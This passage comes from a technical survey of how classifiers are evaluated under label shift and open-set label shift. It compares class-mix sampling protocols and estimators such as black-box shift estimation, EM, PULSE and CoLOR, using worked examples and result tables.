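| 1 | 2.5, 6.6, 11.8, 0.2, 8.4, 2.0, 1.5, 46.4, 18.6, 2.0 | 9 points |
| 10 | 11.5, 8.8, 10.2, 5.8, 10.4, 10.2, 13.0, 10.2, 7.0, 13.0 | 3 points |

A single draw gives little information about the mixes that a value of α usually produces. In the table, the largest class is slightly bigger at α = 1 than at α = 0.1, although α = 0.1 usually gives more extreme mixes. Zhang and colleagues therefore average over 50 draws for each value.

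The same α can also mean different things in different papers. Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023), in *RLSbench*, multiply α by the original share of each class, so that mixes vary around the original one:

β_y = α · p₀(y)

This makes sense when the original classes are unequal, since a rare class then usually stays rare. But with ten equal classes, p₀(y) is 0.1, so α = 10 in this formula gives every class a parameter of 1. Zhang and colleagues would call the same distribution α = 1. A reader who compares the two papers' results at α = 10 is therefore comparing a large shift with a small one.

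Hu and Barria (2025), in *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors*, add a **shuffled long tail**. Class sizes shrink by a constant factor, n_i = ⌊N ρ^(i/K)⌋, and a random shuffle assigns the sizes to classes. With N = 1,000, ρ = 0.01 and ten classes numbered from 0, the sizes run from 1,000 and 630 down to 25 and 15. Hu and Barria also train on a long-tailed dataset, so after the shuffle the most common test class may be one with very few training examples. This scheme fixes the degree of imbalance and randomizes only the order of the classes, whereas a Dirichlet draw randomizes the degree of imbalance too.

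### Every mix on a grid, or only mixes that occur

Some applications need only the class proportions, not the labels of individual items. A pollster may want to know what share of tweets about a politician are positive, and an ecologist may want the share of each plankton species in a water sample. Researchers call this task quantification and have argued for years about which class mixes to test on.

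*Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* traces the **artificial-prevalence protocol** to George Forman, who proposed it in 2005 for problems with two classes. The experimenter sets the share of one class to 0%, 5%, 10% and so on up to 100%, and draws several test samples at each of the 21 values. Forman also varied the training mix in the same way, covering every combination of these training and test mixes.

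Reusing predictions reduces the computation needed to test many samples. *QuaPy* (Moreo, Esuli and Sebastiani, 2021), a software library for quantification, classifies the whole pool once and reuses the stored predictions for every sample. But the grid grows quickly with the number of classes. Steps of 5% give 231 mixes for three classes and more than ten million for ten, so experiments with many classes usually draw mixes at random.

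The **natural-prevalence protocol** leaves the class proportions as they are. The experimenter uses an existing test set, or divides a dated collection into weeks or months and lets the mix vary as it naturally did over time. This avoids artificial mixes, but it usually provides few test sets, and their mixes tend to be close to the training mix.

*Tweet Sentiment Quantification* (Moreo and Sebastiani, 2020) repeats a 2016 comparison by Gao and Sebastiani of eight methods on eleven collections of tweets labelled positive, neutral or negative. The 2016 study used the original test set of each collection. Moreo and Sebastiani object that a quantifier takes a whole set of documents as its input, so testing one on eleven sets is as weak as testing a classifier on eleven documents. They instead used 25 samples of 100 tweets at each of the 231 class mixes, or 5,775 samples per collection, and this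 change of protocol led to very different conclusions about which methods work.

The original test sets could hardly have separated good methods from useless ones. In the eleven collections, the share of a class differed between training and test data by only 0.030 on average, so an estimator that ignored the tweets and always returned the training mix would have had an average error of 0.030. Over the grid of 231 mixes, the same estimator would have an average error of about 0.21 if its training classes were equally common. Counting a classifier's predictions gave an error of 0.110 on the grid, and the best methods had errors of about 0.065.

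Larger natural collections have the same weakness. One earlier study divided a year of news stories into 52 weeks and treated each of 99 topics as a separate task, which gave 5,148 natural test sets. According to Moreo and Sebastiani, the vast majority contained very little shift.

Critics of the artificial protocol object that many of its mixes would never occur. Moreo and Sebastiani answer that an experimenter who knows nothing about future mixes has no reason to leave any out, and that quantification is most useful when the mix has changed a lot. They call the protocol the fairest because it makes no assumptions that could favour a particular method.

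The last claim is too strong, because an average over the grid treats every mix as equally important. Suppose between 0.1% and 5% of a clinic's patients have pneumonia, depending on the season. In a grid with steps of 5%, 19 of the 21 mixes lie above that range, so a method could do well on average and still be useless to the clinic. An experimenter who knows the plausible range should fix it before seeing any results, then test closely spaced mixes within it. Otherwise, the grid is a good choice, provided the report gives the error at each size of shift as well as the average.

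### Estimating the new mix from a classifier's predictions

After deployment, nobody controls the mix of classes, and the images often have no labels. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* proposes black-box shift estimation, which estimates the new class proportions from a classifier's predictions.

Take a classifier that, on held-out data from the training distribution, answers "dog" for 90% of dogs and 20% of cats. In a new batch of pictures, it answers "dog" 34% of the time. If q is the unknown share of dogs, correctly labelled dogs contribute 0.9q of the "dog" answers and mislabelled cats contribute 0.2(1 − q):

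0.9q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.34
0.7q = 0.14
q = 0.20

So only 20% of the pictures show dogs. Counting the pictures the classifier labeled as dogs would have given 34%, because the batch contains many cats and the classifier mistakes a fifth of them for dogs.

The calculation assumes that the rates of 90% and 20% still hold in the new batch. Under label shift they do. The classifier's answer depends only on the picture, and the pictures within each class have the same distribution as before. For more than two classes, the same reasoning gives one equation for each possible answer ŷ:

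q(ŷ = i) = Σ_j p(ŷ = i | y = j) · q(y = j)

In matrix form this is μ = Cq, where μ contains the share of each answer in the new batch and C is the confusion matrix measured on the held-out data. The estimate is q = C⁻¹μ. Every class in the new batch must also have occurred in training, and C must be invertible.

If the classifier predicts "dog" for 60% of dogs and 60% of cats, C has no inverse, and the classifier predicts "dog" for 60% of every batch, whatever the mix. The classifier doesn't need to be accurate. One that predicts "dog" for 20% of dogs and 90% of cats is usually wrong, but its predictions are just as informative about the mix as those of the classifier in the example.

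A confusion matrix that is barely invertible also makes the estimate of q noisy. With 500 pictures, the observed 34% has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, and dividing by 0.7 raises this to about 3 points for q. If the classifier had answered "dog" for 50% of dogs and 45% of cats, the divisor would be 0.05, and the standard error of q would be about 45 points.

*Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* reports such failures in practice. The divisor was below 0.05 in 46 of the 100 worst estimates from this kind of correction. Moreo and colleagues' software includes variants that move the classifier's decision threshold to keep the divisor large.

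Estimates can also fall below 0% or above 100%. If only 15% of the answers were "dog", the formula would give a share of −7%, which users normally replace with zero. When a class is so rare that the classifier never predicts it, users can average the predicted probabilities instead of counting answers, or merge the class with another.

The method's error bound grows with the ratios q(y)/p(y), so the estimate is much less reliable when a class makes up 1% of the training data and 50% of the new data, a ratio of 50. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* therefore recommends using equal numbers of training examples per class when the future shift is unknown and the developer can choose.

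The same equations provide a test for whether the mix has changed. If the conditions hold, the class proportions differ between two batches exactly when the proportions of the classifier's answers differ. On handwritten digits with half of the fives removed from the training data, comparing answers detected the shift more often than comparing the images directly. A change in the answers can have other causes, so it shows that the mix has changed only if label shift is the right assumption.

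Black-box shift estimation uses the tested model's output, but the experimenter sets the true mix separately by counting labelled pictures, so the evaluation isn't circular. Suppose half of the test pictures are dogs, and a new camera reduces the share of dogs that the classifier labels "dog" from 90% to 60%. The classifier now answers "dog" for 40% of all the pictures, and the formula, which still uses the old rates, returns an estimate of 29% dogs. The experimenter can see that this is 21 points too low. If the estimate were also used as the true mix, the measured error would be zero for any classifier.

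### Mixes that change over time

A shelter's mix may drift over a year or swing back and forth with the seasons. Wu and colleagues simulate such streams with two mixes of the CIFAR-10 classes. In q₁, 55% of pictures show dogs and each other class has 5%, and in q₂ cats have the 55%. One picture arrives at each of T = 100,000 steps, and the mix q_t follows one of four patterns:

- Constant: q_t = q₁ throughout.
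- Monotone: q_t = (1 − t/T) q₁ + (t/T) q₂.
- Periodic: q_t switches between q₁ and q₂ at a fixed interval of 100, 1,000 or 10,000 steps.
- Exponential periodic: the switches come at steps k, k², k³ and so on, with k = 2 or 5.

A classifier that never adapts had an error rate of 11.6% under the monotone pattern and all three periodic ones. The linear formula predicts this because the average class mix over the whole stream is the same for all four patterns. The order of the mixes affects only methods that adapt as they go.

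One such method estimates the current mix from the last w pictures. A single answer gives a very rough estimate. In the two-class example, the answer "dog" counts as a dog share of (1 − 0.2)/0.7 = 1.14, and "cat" as (0 − 0.2)/0.7 = −0.29. The average over 34% "dog" and 66% "cat" answers is again 0.20. A long window reduces the noise but reacts slowly to changes in the mix.

With a window of 1,000 pictures and a switch every 10,000 steps, the error rate fell to 7.8%. With a window of 100 and a switch every 100 steps, it rose to 12.2%, worse than not adapting. In the second setting, most of the pictures in the window come from the previous phase for the first half of each phase. An experimenter who tested only one interval could have concluded either that the method helps or that it hurts, depending on the interval.

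Wu and colleagues also used a natural stream of computer-science preprints sorted by date, in which a classifier assigned each abstract to one of 23 fields. Its error rate on the most recent quarter was 27.2% without adapting, 30.1% when adapting with a window of 100, and 25.9% with a window of 10,000. The best fixed adjustment, chosen with the true labels, reached 25.6%, so none of the windows was as successful as in the simulations. Researchers may also have changed how they write about a field over time, so this stream may test more than label shift.

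### A 2026 comparison of estimators

Zhang and colleagues compared four ways to estimate a new mix on CIFAR-10 and on handwritten digits. The simplest counts the classifier's answers without correcting them. RLLS is a version of black-box shift estimation that holds back extreme estimates. Expectation-maximisation (EM), the oldest of the three corrections, starts from the training mix and repeatedly updates it:

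new q(y) = average over the pictures x of [ (q(y)/p(y)) · p(y|x) / Σ_j (q(j)/p(j)) · p(j|x) ]

Each round adjusts every picture's class probabilities to the current estimate of the mix, then averages them to get the next estimate. Zhang and colleagues propose LEIP, which first counts the predicted classes of the pictures with the most confident predictions. It then takes the rest in order of decreasing confidence, adjusting each prediction to the mix counted so far and adding the result to the count.

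The table gives the mean squared error, in thousandths, of the estimated ratios q(y)/p(y) on CIFAR-10, with 2,500 labelled validation images. "Calibrated" means that the classifier's probabilities were first brought closer to the true frequencies by vector scaling, which rescales and shifts each class's logit separately.

| Estimator | α = 0.1 | α = 1 | α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting answers | 50.1 | 9.23 | 1.30 |
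| RLLS, uncalibrated | 5.27 | 2.55 | 1.62 |
| EM, uncalibrated | 14.06 | 3.37 | 1.45 |
| LEIP, uncalibrated | 12.62 | 2.83 | 1.08 |
| RLLS, calibrated | 4.07 | 2.17 | 1.26 |
| EM, calibrated | 0.89 | 1.12 | 1.03 |
| LEIP, calibrated | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.35 |

Under the larger shifts, calibration mattered more than the choice between EM and LEIP. It reduced EM's error at α = 0.1 from 14.06 to 0.89 but barely helped RLLS, which already uses the confusion matrix to correct for the classifier's mistakes. RLLS did best among the uncalibrated methods, but Zhang and colleagues found that EM and LEIP did better when p(y) came from counting validation labels instead of averaging the classifier's probabilities.

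Correction can make an estimate worse. With only 1,000 validation pictures and α = 10, counting the answers had an error of 1.41, lower than every corrected estimate, calibrated or not. The mix had hardly changed, so the corrections added more noise than they removed bias. Testing only severe shifts would not have revealed this.

A better estimate of the mix doesn't guarantee a better classifier either. At α = 0.1, adjusting predictions to the estimated mix raised accuracy slightly but clearly lowered average recall across classes. The adjusted classifier avoided false alarms for rare classes partly by missing more of their real examples. At larger α, accuracy hardly changed.

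### When the pictures within a class change too

Every method in that comparison assumes that p(x|y) stays fixed, which resampling from a single pool guarantees. In real data, the mix of classes rarely changes while p(x|y) stays fixed. Garg and colleagues note that during the COVID-19 pandemic, the share of positive tests changed along with the treatments, the ages of the patients and the virus itself.

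*Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* measures what happens to the corrections when this assumption fails, using product reviews labelled positive or negative. One experiment changed only the share of positive reviews. Another kept that share at one half but trained on reviews of electronics and tested on reviews of books. The figures are average errors in the estimated share of positive reviews:

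| Method | Share of positive reviews changed by 50 points | Electronics to books, same share |
|---|---|---|
| Counting answers | 0.167 | 0.107 |
| Averaging probabilities | 0.160 | 0.065 |
| Count corrected as above | 0.089 | 0.147 |
| EM | 0.024 | 0.200 |

EM was the best method in the first experiment and the worst in the second, where it reported a shift of 20 points although the class mix had not changed. EM assumes that only the class mix can change, so it treated the difference between books and electronics as a difference in the share of positive reviews.

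Some shifts only look like label shift. If the shelter's additional dogs are all greyhounds, the share of dogs rises, but so does the share of greyhounds among the dogs. The paper simulates this by adding or removing only positive book reviews. Corrected estimates became worse than under true label shift, while plain counting improved. When positive book reviews were scarce, counting tended to overestimate the positive share. But most of the remaining positive reviews were about electronics, and the classifier had seen fewer of those in training and mistook more of them for negative ones, which partly offset the overestimate.

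A practitioner can roughly test the assumption without labels by weighting the training examples to match the estimated class mix and checking whether their features then resemble those of the new data. If the features differ by more than sampling error can explain, the change isn't label shift alone.

Garg and colleagues built their benchmark around such combined changes. They took 56 pairs of source and target data from 14 collections, including satellite images from different years, tissue slides from different hospitals and census records from different US states. The source and target in each pair have the same classes, but the examples within each class differ in ways that arose naturally. They tested each pair at five levels of label shift, from none to α = 0.5, with two random seeds per level, for 560 combinations in all. They varied only the target's class mix, reasoning that developers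 can often choose their training data but have little control over the data that arrives later.

This design separates the two changes fairly well. The target pictures at every level come from the same pool, so if a method does well without label shift and badly at α = 0.5, the change in class mix must be the cause. Garg and colleagues trained over 30,000 models to test 13 domain adaptation methods, which use unlabelled target data to adjust a classifier to its new setting.

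Most methods helped when the class mix stayed about the same, but at α = 0.5, all the popular ones except Noisy Student often did worse than a classifier trained on the source data alone. Some of these methods train the network to make source and target features look alike. If half of the source pictures and nine-tenths of the target pictures show dogs, and the rest show cats, the two sets of features can match only if the network gives some dogs the features of cats.

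Two simple steps recovered much of the lost accuracy. The first balances the classes during training, using the model's own predictions as labels for the target data. The second adjusts the trained classifier to an estimate of the target class mix. Together they often raised accuracy by 2 to 10 percentage points under large shifts and changed it by less than half a point when the mix stayed the same. No method was best on every dataset. The estimate came from methods such as RLLS, which rely on an assumption that these datasets violate. A correction can therefore still be useful when the assumption is only roughly true.

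Garg and colleagues also warn that some earlier papers let target labels leak into their comparisons by tuning their methods on labelled target data, which a user of domain adaptation doesn't have. Using target labels just to decide when to stop training changed accuracy by about 2 points on images and 8 on tabular data.

### Repeated pictures from small classes

A severe shift can require more examples of a class than the pool contains. The CIFAR-10 test set has 1,000 pictures per class. In one of Zhang and colleagues' example draws, at α = 0.5, a single class makes up 69.3% of the mix, so a test set of 10,000 would need 6,930 pictures of it. If experimenters sample with replacement to reach that number, each picture appears about seven times on average. A standard error calculated as if the 6,930 pictures were independent would then be almost three times too small for that class.

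Sampling without replacement avoids repeats but limits the size of the test set to

n ≤ min over y of N_y / q(y)

where N_y is the number of pictures of class y in the pool. For this draw the limit is 1,443. Zhang and colleagues chose this option and made each test set as large as possible. With about 3,000 pictures per class in their pool, the α = 0.1 draw shown earlier allows some 6,800 test pictures and the α = 10 draw about 23,000. The more severe shifts therefore tend to have smaller test sets, which may account for part of the larger errors at α = 0.1. Choosing one size that every mix allows would remove this difference.

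Repeats also occur between samples. In their tweet experiments, Moreo and Sebastiani drew 5,775 samples of 100 from the 787 test tweets in the smallest collection. Each tweet appeared in more than 700 samples on average, so a significance test that treats the samples as independent will make small differences look more certain than they are. The methods' similar performance across all eleven collections is stronger evidence.

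### Mixes chosen against one model

An experimenter who wants a hard test may look for the mix of classes on which a model makes the most errors. Because accuracy is linear in q(y), that mix consists entirely of the class with the lowest recall. The classifier with recalls of 95% for dogs and 60% for cats, for example, does worst on a test set of only cats.

Suppose a second classifier has the opposite recalls, 60% for dogs and 95% for cats. On the test set of cats, the first classifier scores 60% and the second scores 95%. Searching with the second classifier instead would reverse the scores, just as filtering pictures with a different model can.

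Experimenters can still report a worst case if they fix the set of mixes in advance and find each model's worst mix within it. If the share of dogs can range from 10% to 90%, both classifiers have a worst-case accuracy of 63.5%, the first at 10% dogs and the rival at 90%.

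## Adding an unseen class to a changed mix

In the label-shift protocols described so far, every class in the test data also appeared in training. If the shelter starts sending frogs as well as extra dogs, the test data has both a changed mix and a class that was absent from training.

Methods that estimate only the mix of known classes can hide a new one. For example, if the classifier that answers "dog" for 90% of dogs and 20% of cats also answers "dog" for half of all frogs, it will answer "dog" 54% of the time on a batch of 40% dogs, 40% cats and 20% frogs. Black-box shift estimation converts this into 49% dogs and 51% cats, which looks plausible but omits the frogs.

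### Open-set label shift

Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022), in *Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift*, give this combination a formal definition. They number the known classes from 1 to k and pool all unseen classes as class k + 1. If p_s is the training distribution and p_t the test distribution, open-set label shift requires

p_s(x|y = j) = p_t(x|y = j) for every known class j
p_s(y = k + 1) = 0
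p_s(y = j) ≥ c > 0 for every known class j

The shares of the known classes may change, but their appearance must stay the same. The unseen class has share π = p_t(y = k + 1). If π = 0, the definition reduces to ordinary label shift. If k = 1, it reduces to positive-unlabelled (PU) learning, where a method gets labelled examples of one class and an unlabelled mixture of that class and everything else. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data*, give the example of an ecologist who has confirmed sightings of a species and a sample of sites where it may or may not live.

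A method for open-set label shift receives labelled training data and an unlabelled test batch. It must estimate every class's share of the batch and give each picture one of k + 1 labels. Most OOD detectors don't have access to the test batch before scoring it, so a comparison of the two should mention that open-set label shift methods have this advantage.

### Why the data alone don't determine the unseen share

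Suppose dogs are the only known class, and 80% of dog pictures are taken indoors and 20% outdoors. Half of the pictures in a test batch are indoors and half outdoors. If a share u of the frog pictures is indoors, then

0.8(1 − π) + πu = 0.5, so u = 0.8 − 0.3/π

Every π from 0.375 to 1 gives a possible value of u. The batch could be 37.5% frogs, all outdoors, or 60% frogs with 30% of them indoors. It could even contain no dogs. More pictures would not help, because the calculation already assumes that the proportions are known exactly.

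If we also know that frogs never appear indoors, we can determine π. All the indoor pictures must then show dogs. They make up 50% of the batch and 80% of the dog pictures, so dog pictures are 0.5/0.8 = 62.5% of the batch and π is 0.375.

Liu and colleagues prove that the same problem arises with any number of known classes. We can multiply every known share by some ρ between 0 and 1 and move the pictures this removes into the unseen class. The unseen class then contains some pets as well as frogs, but the batch as a whole is unchanged.

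The evaluator still knows the true π, so the ambiguity affects only the method under test, which can give a wrong answer that fits its data perfectly. Before attributing an error to the method, the evaluator needs to know whether the test met the conditions under which π can be determined from the data.

### Conditions that make the share identifiable

**Weak positivity** requires a set of inputs that the unseen class never produces. On that set, the known classes' distributions must be linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted combination of the others. Garg and colleagues prove that this condition is necessary whenever every class has a positive share. It isn't sufficient, because the method isn't given that set. In their counterexample with two known classes and five possible inputs, the same data fit an unseen share of 40% or 31%, each with its own set of inputs that the unseen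 class never produces.

**Strong positivity** requires every known class to have some inputs that no other class produces, known or unseen. Some pictures must be unmistakably of dogs and others unmistakably of cats, though the rest may be ambiguous. The share of class j is then

p_t(y = j) = min over x of p_t(x)/p_s(x|y = j)

taken over inputs that class j can produce. In the example, the ratio is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 indoors and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 outdoors, so the minimum gives the correct share of dogs.

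**Separability** requires that the unseen class never produce an input that a known class could produce. If frogs are the unseen class, they must never be confusable with cats or dogs, but cats and dogs may overlap with each other as long as their distributions are linearly independent. The indoor-outdoor example fails this condition because dogs and frogs both appear outdoors. Either strong positivity or separability is enough to identify π under open-set label shift.

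### How PULSE estimates the unseen share

Under strong positivity, a method could solve a separate PU problem for each known class and assign the remaining share to the unseen class. But PU methods tend to overestimate the known class's share. With many classes, these errors add up and may leave little or nothing for the unseen class.

PULSE, the method that Garg and colleagues propose, solves just one PU problem, after correcting the mix of known classes:

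1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labelled known classes.
2. For each class, find a confidence threshold above which almost all pictures belong to that class. If 40% of held-out dogs and 12% of the test batch exceed the threshold for "dog", estimate the share of dogs as 0.12/0.40 = 30%.
3. Rescale the estimates to add up to one. They now describe the mix among known classes only, and an overestimate common to all of them cancels out.
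4. Resample the training pictures to match that mix.
5. Train a second network, the discriminator, to tell the resampled pictures from the test batch. Estimate the known share of the batch with another threshold, drop that fraction of test pictures, starting with those that look most familiar, and retrain on the rest as provisional examples of the new class. Repeat until the training error settles.
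6. Use the discriminator to decide how likely a picture is to be new, and divide the remaining probability among the known classes with the first classifier, adjusted to the new mix.

Garg and colleagues compared PULSE with methods that call a picture new when an uncertainty score crosses a fixed threshold. Three of these are UAN, CMU and DANCE. The results below are for CIFAR-100, with 85 known classes and 15 unseen ones that made up 29.8% of the test batch:

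| Method | Overall accuracy | Unseen-class pictures caught | Error in unseen share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, never answers "new" | 46.6% | – | – |
| UAN | 18.1% | 14.8% | 13.3 points |
| CMU | 35.4% | 15.5% | 16.1 points |
| DANCE | 47.3% | 1.2% | 28.0 points |
| Discriminator without mix correction | 45.8% | 39.1% | 4.6 points |
| Separate PU problem for each class | 36.3% | 99.1% | 29.8 points |
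| PULSE | 63.4% | 63.5% | 7.8 points |

PULSE had the best overall accuracy on all seven datasets in the main comparison, which also included news posts, mouse cells and skin diseases. However, the plain discriminator estimated π more accurately on CIFAR-100.

The threshold methods ran with default settings. When Garg and colleagues removed one training term and tuned the threshold on CIFAR-10, DANCE's accuracy rose from 70.4% to 75.6% and UAN's from 15.4% to 33.1%. PULSE reached 86.1% without such tuning. But the threshold methods were designed for a broader problem in which the appearance of known classes may also change. Here the training and test images of each known class came from the same pool, which is what PULSE assumes.

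### A model that allows overlap

Strong positivity and separability exclude many ordinary distributions. Two normal distributions, for example, overlap everywhere. Liu and colleagues replace these conditions with an assumption about how the classes are related:

f_k(x) = f_0(x) · exp(α_k + β_kᵀφ(x))

f_0 is the distribution of one known class and can take nearly any form. φ(x) is a list of features chosen in advance, and α_k and β_k are fitted for each other class, including the unseen one. The logarithm of the ratio between any two classes must therefore be linear in the chosen features. A blend of frogs and a few dogs generally doesn't fit this formula even when frogs alone do, which rules out the alternative explanations that made π ambiguous.

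The method fits the model with a version of expectation-maximisation that also refits the class formulas by logistic regression in each round. Unlike PULSE, it gives a confidence interval for each share.

In simulations with four overlapping normal distributions and an unseen share of 40%, the new model's typical error in π was 4 percentage points, compared with about 10 for PULSE. The 95% intervals contained the true share in 93% to 95% of runs. But normal distributions with equal spread fit the new model exactly and violate PULSE's conditions, so PULSE was bound to perform poorly.

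A dataset of mobile phones in four price ranges is a fairer test. Liu and colleagues held out the most expensive range and built a test batch with these shares:

| Price range | True share | PULSE | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 20% | 11.2% | 20.7% |
| Second | 20% | 13.3% | 18.8% |
| Third | 20% | 36.8% | 19.1% |
| Highest (unseen) | 40% | 38.8% | 41.4% |

PULSE estimated the unseen class's share slightly better than the new method did, but its estimates of the known classes' shares were far off. In a related experiment on the same phones, the new method classified 94.5% correctly and PULSE 78.9%. For images, Liu and colleagues suggest taking φ from a pretrained network, but they tested only simulated data and phone specifications. They leave the question of how a wrong formula would affect the results for later work.

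### When the known classes change too

Both methods assume that dogs at test look like dogs in training. *Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift* (Chaudhari, Wald and Saria, 2025) drops this assumption. It defines "background shift" as any change in the distribution of the known classes, as long as every kind of known-class input at test could also have occurred in training.

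Strong positivity is then no longer enough. Suppose a few training pictures of pets are blurred and a few others were taken in snow, while the test batch is half blurred and half snowy. In one world the blurred test pictures show pets and the snowy ones show a new animal, and in another the reverse is true. The training data and the unlabelled batch are identical in both worlds, so an algorithm that gets one right gets the other wrong. Chaudhari and colleagues use a construction like this to prove that no algorithm can guarantee better than chance. This example cannot occur under ordinary label shift, because blurred and snowy pictures would have to stay rare within each known class.

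They therefore require separability, meaning that the new animal never looks like anything in training. A method with unlimited data can then find it by searching for inputs that occur only in the test batch. With limited data, a discriminator may instead learn to recognise known pictures that were rare in training, especially when these outnumber the new class.

Their method, CoLOR, limits this mistake with a constraint. It trains several detectors to flag different shares of the test batch, from 2% to 45%, while flagging as few training pictures as possible. It then keeps the detector that flags the most test pictures among those that flag fewer than 1% of held-out training pictures.

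In one experiment, Chaudhari and colleagues used indoor scenes as the known classes and outdoor scenes, about 7% of the test batch, as the unseen class. They created background shift by changing the proportions of subtypes, such as bakeries and banquet halls, within the known classes. Without this shift, a plain discriminator had an area under the precision-recall curve of 1.00 and CoLOR had 0.99. With it, the discriminator's score fell to 0.54 and CoLOR's fell to 0.91. An evaluator who added the unseen class without shifting the known classes would have found no reason to prefer CoLOR.

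PULSE scored only 0.20 without background shift and 0.15 with it, so most of its difficulty on this dataset must have a cause other than the shift.

### Setting the unseen share and the known mix separately

To find out which change a method can't handle, an evaluator should hold out whole classes and control the two parts of the mix independently. If r(j) is the share of class j among the known pictures, the test shares are

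p_t(y = j) = (1 − π) · r(j),  p_t(y = k + 1) = π

With π = 20% and nine dogs for every cat, 1,000 pictures contain 720 dogs, 80 cats and 200 frogs. At π = 50%, they contain 450 dogs, 50 cats and 500 frogs. The mix of dogs and cats, r, is the same in both batches, so the evaluator can measure the effect of adding frogs. Keeping π fixed and changing r measures the effect of ordinary label shift. The values of r can come from a grid or a Dirichlet draw. Background shift needs a third setting, such as the proportion of greyhounds among the dogs.

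Any pretraining data must also exclude the held-out classes. Garg and colleagues trained their CIFAR networks from scratch in the main experiments because ImageNet, the usual pretraining set, includes classes that overlap with the held-out ones.

An evaluation should report the error in π separately from the error in the known mix. It should first rescale the known shares to add up to one, because otherwise an error in π also causes errors in those shares. For the phones, PULSE's error in π is 1.2 points, while the absolute errors in its rescaled known mix add up to 53 points. The new method's figures are 1.4 and 4 points.

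Estimating π, the share of pictures that belong to the unseen class, is a different task from recognising individual pictures. On CIFAR-100, solving a separate positive-unlabelled (PU) problem for each class caught 99.1% of the unseen-class pictures, yet its error in π was as large as π itself, meaning it estimated that there were none. It also labelled only 22.6% of known-class pictures correctly. Accuracy on known classes should count a known-class picture wrongly flagged as new as an error. Overall accuracy is then the average of known-class accuracy and the share of unseen-class pictures caught, weighted by 1 − π and π.

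Published results can be checked this way, because overall accuracy is an average of the accuracies on known and unseen classes and can't be lower than both. For PULSE on CIFAR-10, Garg and colleagues report 91.8% on known classes, 88.4% on the unseen class and 86.1% overall. The known-class figure probably excludes pets that the discriminator rejected. Calculated from the other two figures, accuracy on known classes is about 85.5%.

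### Testing only one unseen share

The choice of π can determine which method scores higher. Suppose one fixed classifier is right on 90% of pets and detects 40% of frogs, while another is right on 75% of pets and detects 95% of frogs. With 10% frogs, the first has an overall accuracy of 85% and the second 77%. With 50% frogs, the first drops to 65% and the second rises to 85%. Methods that adapt to the batch can also behave differently as π changes, so an evaluator has to run them again at each value.

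Garg and colleagues tested three values of π, the unseen class's share, on CIFAR-10. When the share was 21.5%, PULSE reached 86.1% accuracy, compared with 83.6% for solving separate PU problems. When it was 58.3%, PULSE reached 83.7%, compared with 89.9%. But they raised the share by holding out more classes, which also made the new class more varied and reduced the number of known classes. Keeping the same held-out classes and drawing more or fewer images from them would have isolated the effect of π.

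Testing small shares is especially important. Chaudhari and colleagues found that CoLOR's advantage was clearest when the unseen class made up less than 20% of the batch, and other methods quickly caught up above 30%. Below 1%, all the baselines failed. The range should also include π = 0, to measure how often a method reports a new class when there is none.

### Held-out classes that resemble known ones

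If the held-out class looks like a known one, a method may estimate π wrongly however much data it has. In the example of indoor and outdoor pictures, if the batch is really 60% frogs and 30% of those frogs are indoors, a method that assumes frogs never appear indoors will still report 37.5% frogs. The estimate is too low because the method counts every indoor frog as a dog.

An evaluator can check for overlap between known and held-out classes by using labels that the tested method doesn't get. Chaudhari and colleagues trained a classifier on labelled examples of both and regarded an AUROC above 0.98 as good evidence of separability. Their product-review categories fell short of this, though CoLOR still had the highest average AUROC on them, 0.79 against 0.76 for the next best method. A low score on this check can also mean that the classifier was too weak to find a real difference.

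Dropping every class that fails the check would make the test too easy, since a new disease may well resemble an old one. It is better to check the held-out pictures for known content, then report results for separable and overlapping classes separately. Overlap doesn't always ruin the estimate. When Garg and colleagues trained on faces aged up to 70 and held out older ones, PULSE's estimate of the unseen share was off by only 1 point, although neighbouring age groups surely look alike. But its overall accuracy was only 56.8%.

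## Testing models whose training data is vast or unknown

An external definition of novelty needs a reference dataset. If that dataset is a folder of 10,000 cat and dog photographs, anyone can check that it contains no frogs, but this kind of check isn't possible for most large models. Vision models learn from hundreds of millions of web images, which include almost every animal and style an evaluator might think of. Language models learn from much of the public web, which also leaves out very little. The makers of the leading language models keep their training data secret, so outsiders can't check what it excludes.

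### New to the task, familiar from pretraining

Many classifiers now have two training sets. A developer takes a network already pretrained on a large general collection and fine-tunes it on labelled pictures for a particular task. If the task's labels are "cat" and "dog", frog is an unseen class relative to those labels, even if the pretraining data included thousands of frog pictures. An evaluator who calls a class "unseen" therefore has to say whether it is absent only from the task's labels or also from the pretraining data.

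In *Can Pre-trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?*, Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023) measured how OOD detection changes when the pretraining data includes the OOD classes. They took ResNet-50 networks pretrained on ImageNet-1K, trained a new last layer on CIFAR-10, and used maximum softmax probability (MSP) as the detector. The OOD inputs were test images from 30 ImageNet classes. The networks had trained on other images from those classes, but not on the test images themselves.

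| Pretraining method | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | AUROC, 30 ImageNet classes | AUROC, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 90.7% | 95.8% | 88.3% |
| BYOL | 92.2% | 86.0% | 86.6% |
| SwAV | 91.9% | 81.1% | 85.0% |
| MoCo v2 | 90.4% | 69.4% | 84.8% |

Supervised pretraining uses the class labels, while the other three methods learn from pictures without labels. The four networks were about equally accurate, but MSP detected the ImageNet classes far better with the supervised network. Miyai and colleagues explain that supervised pretraining pulls pictures of the same class together, so each pretraining class forms a compact group outside the regions that the new last layer assigns to known classes. The other methods scatter the pictures, and some fall inside those regions.

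They treated CIFAR-100 as unfamiliar to the networks because its pictures have low resolution. But ImageNet also contains lions and oranges, two of CIFAR-100's classes, so the last two columns don't cleanly separate familiar classes from unfamiliar ones. Comparing networks within a column is safer, since every network gets the same pictures.

*In or Out?* (2023) splits the unseen classes of NINCO by whether they also occur in ImageNet-21K, a common pretraining set. Most models and detectors did better on the classes that occur in it. However, one group has 9 classes and the other 55, and some classes are harder than others, so pretraining may not explain the difference.

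### Styles that models have already seen

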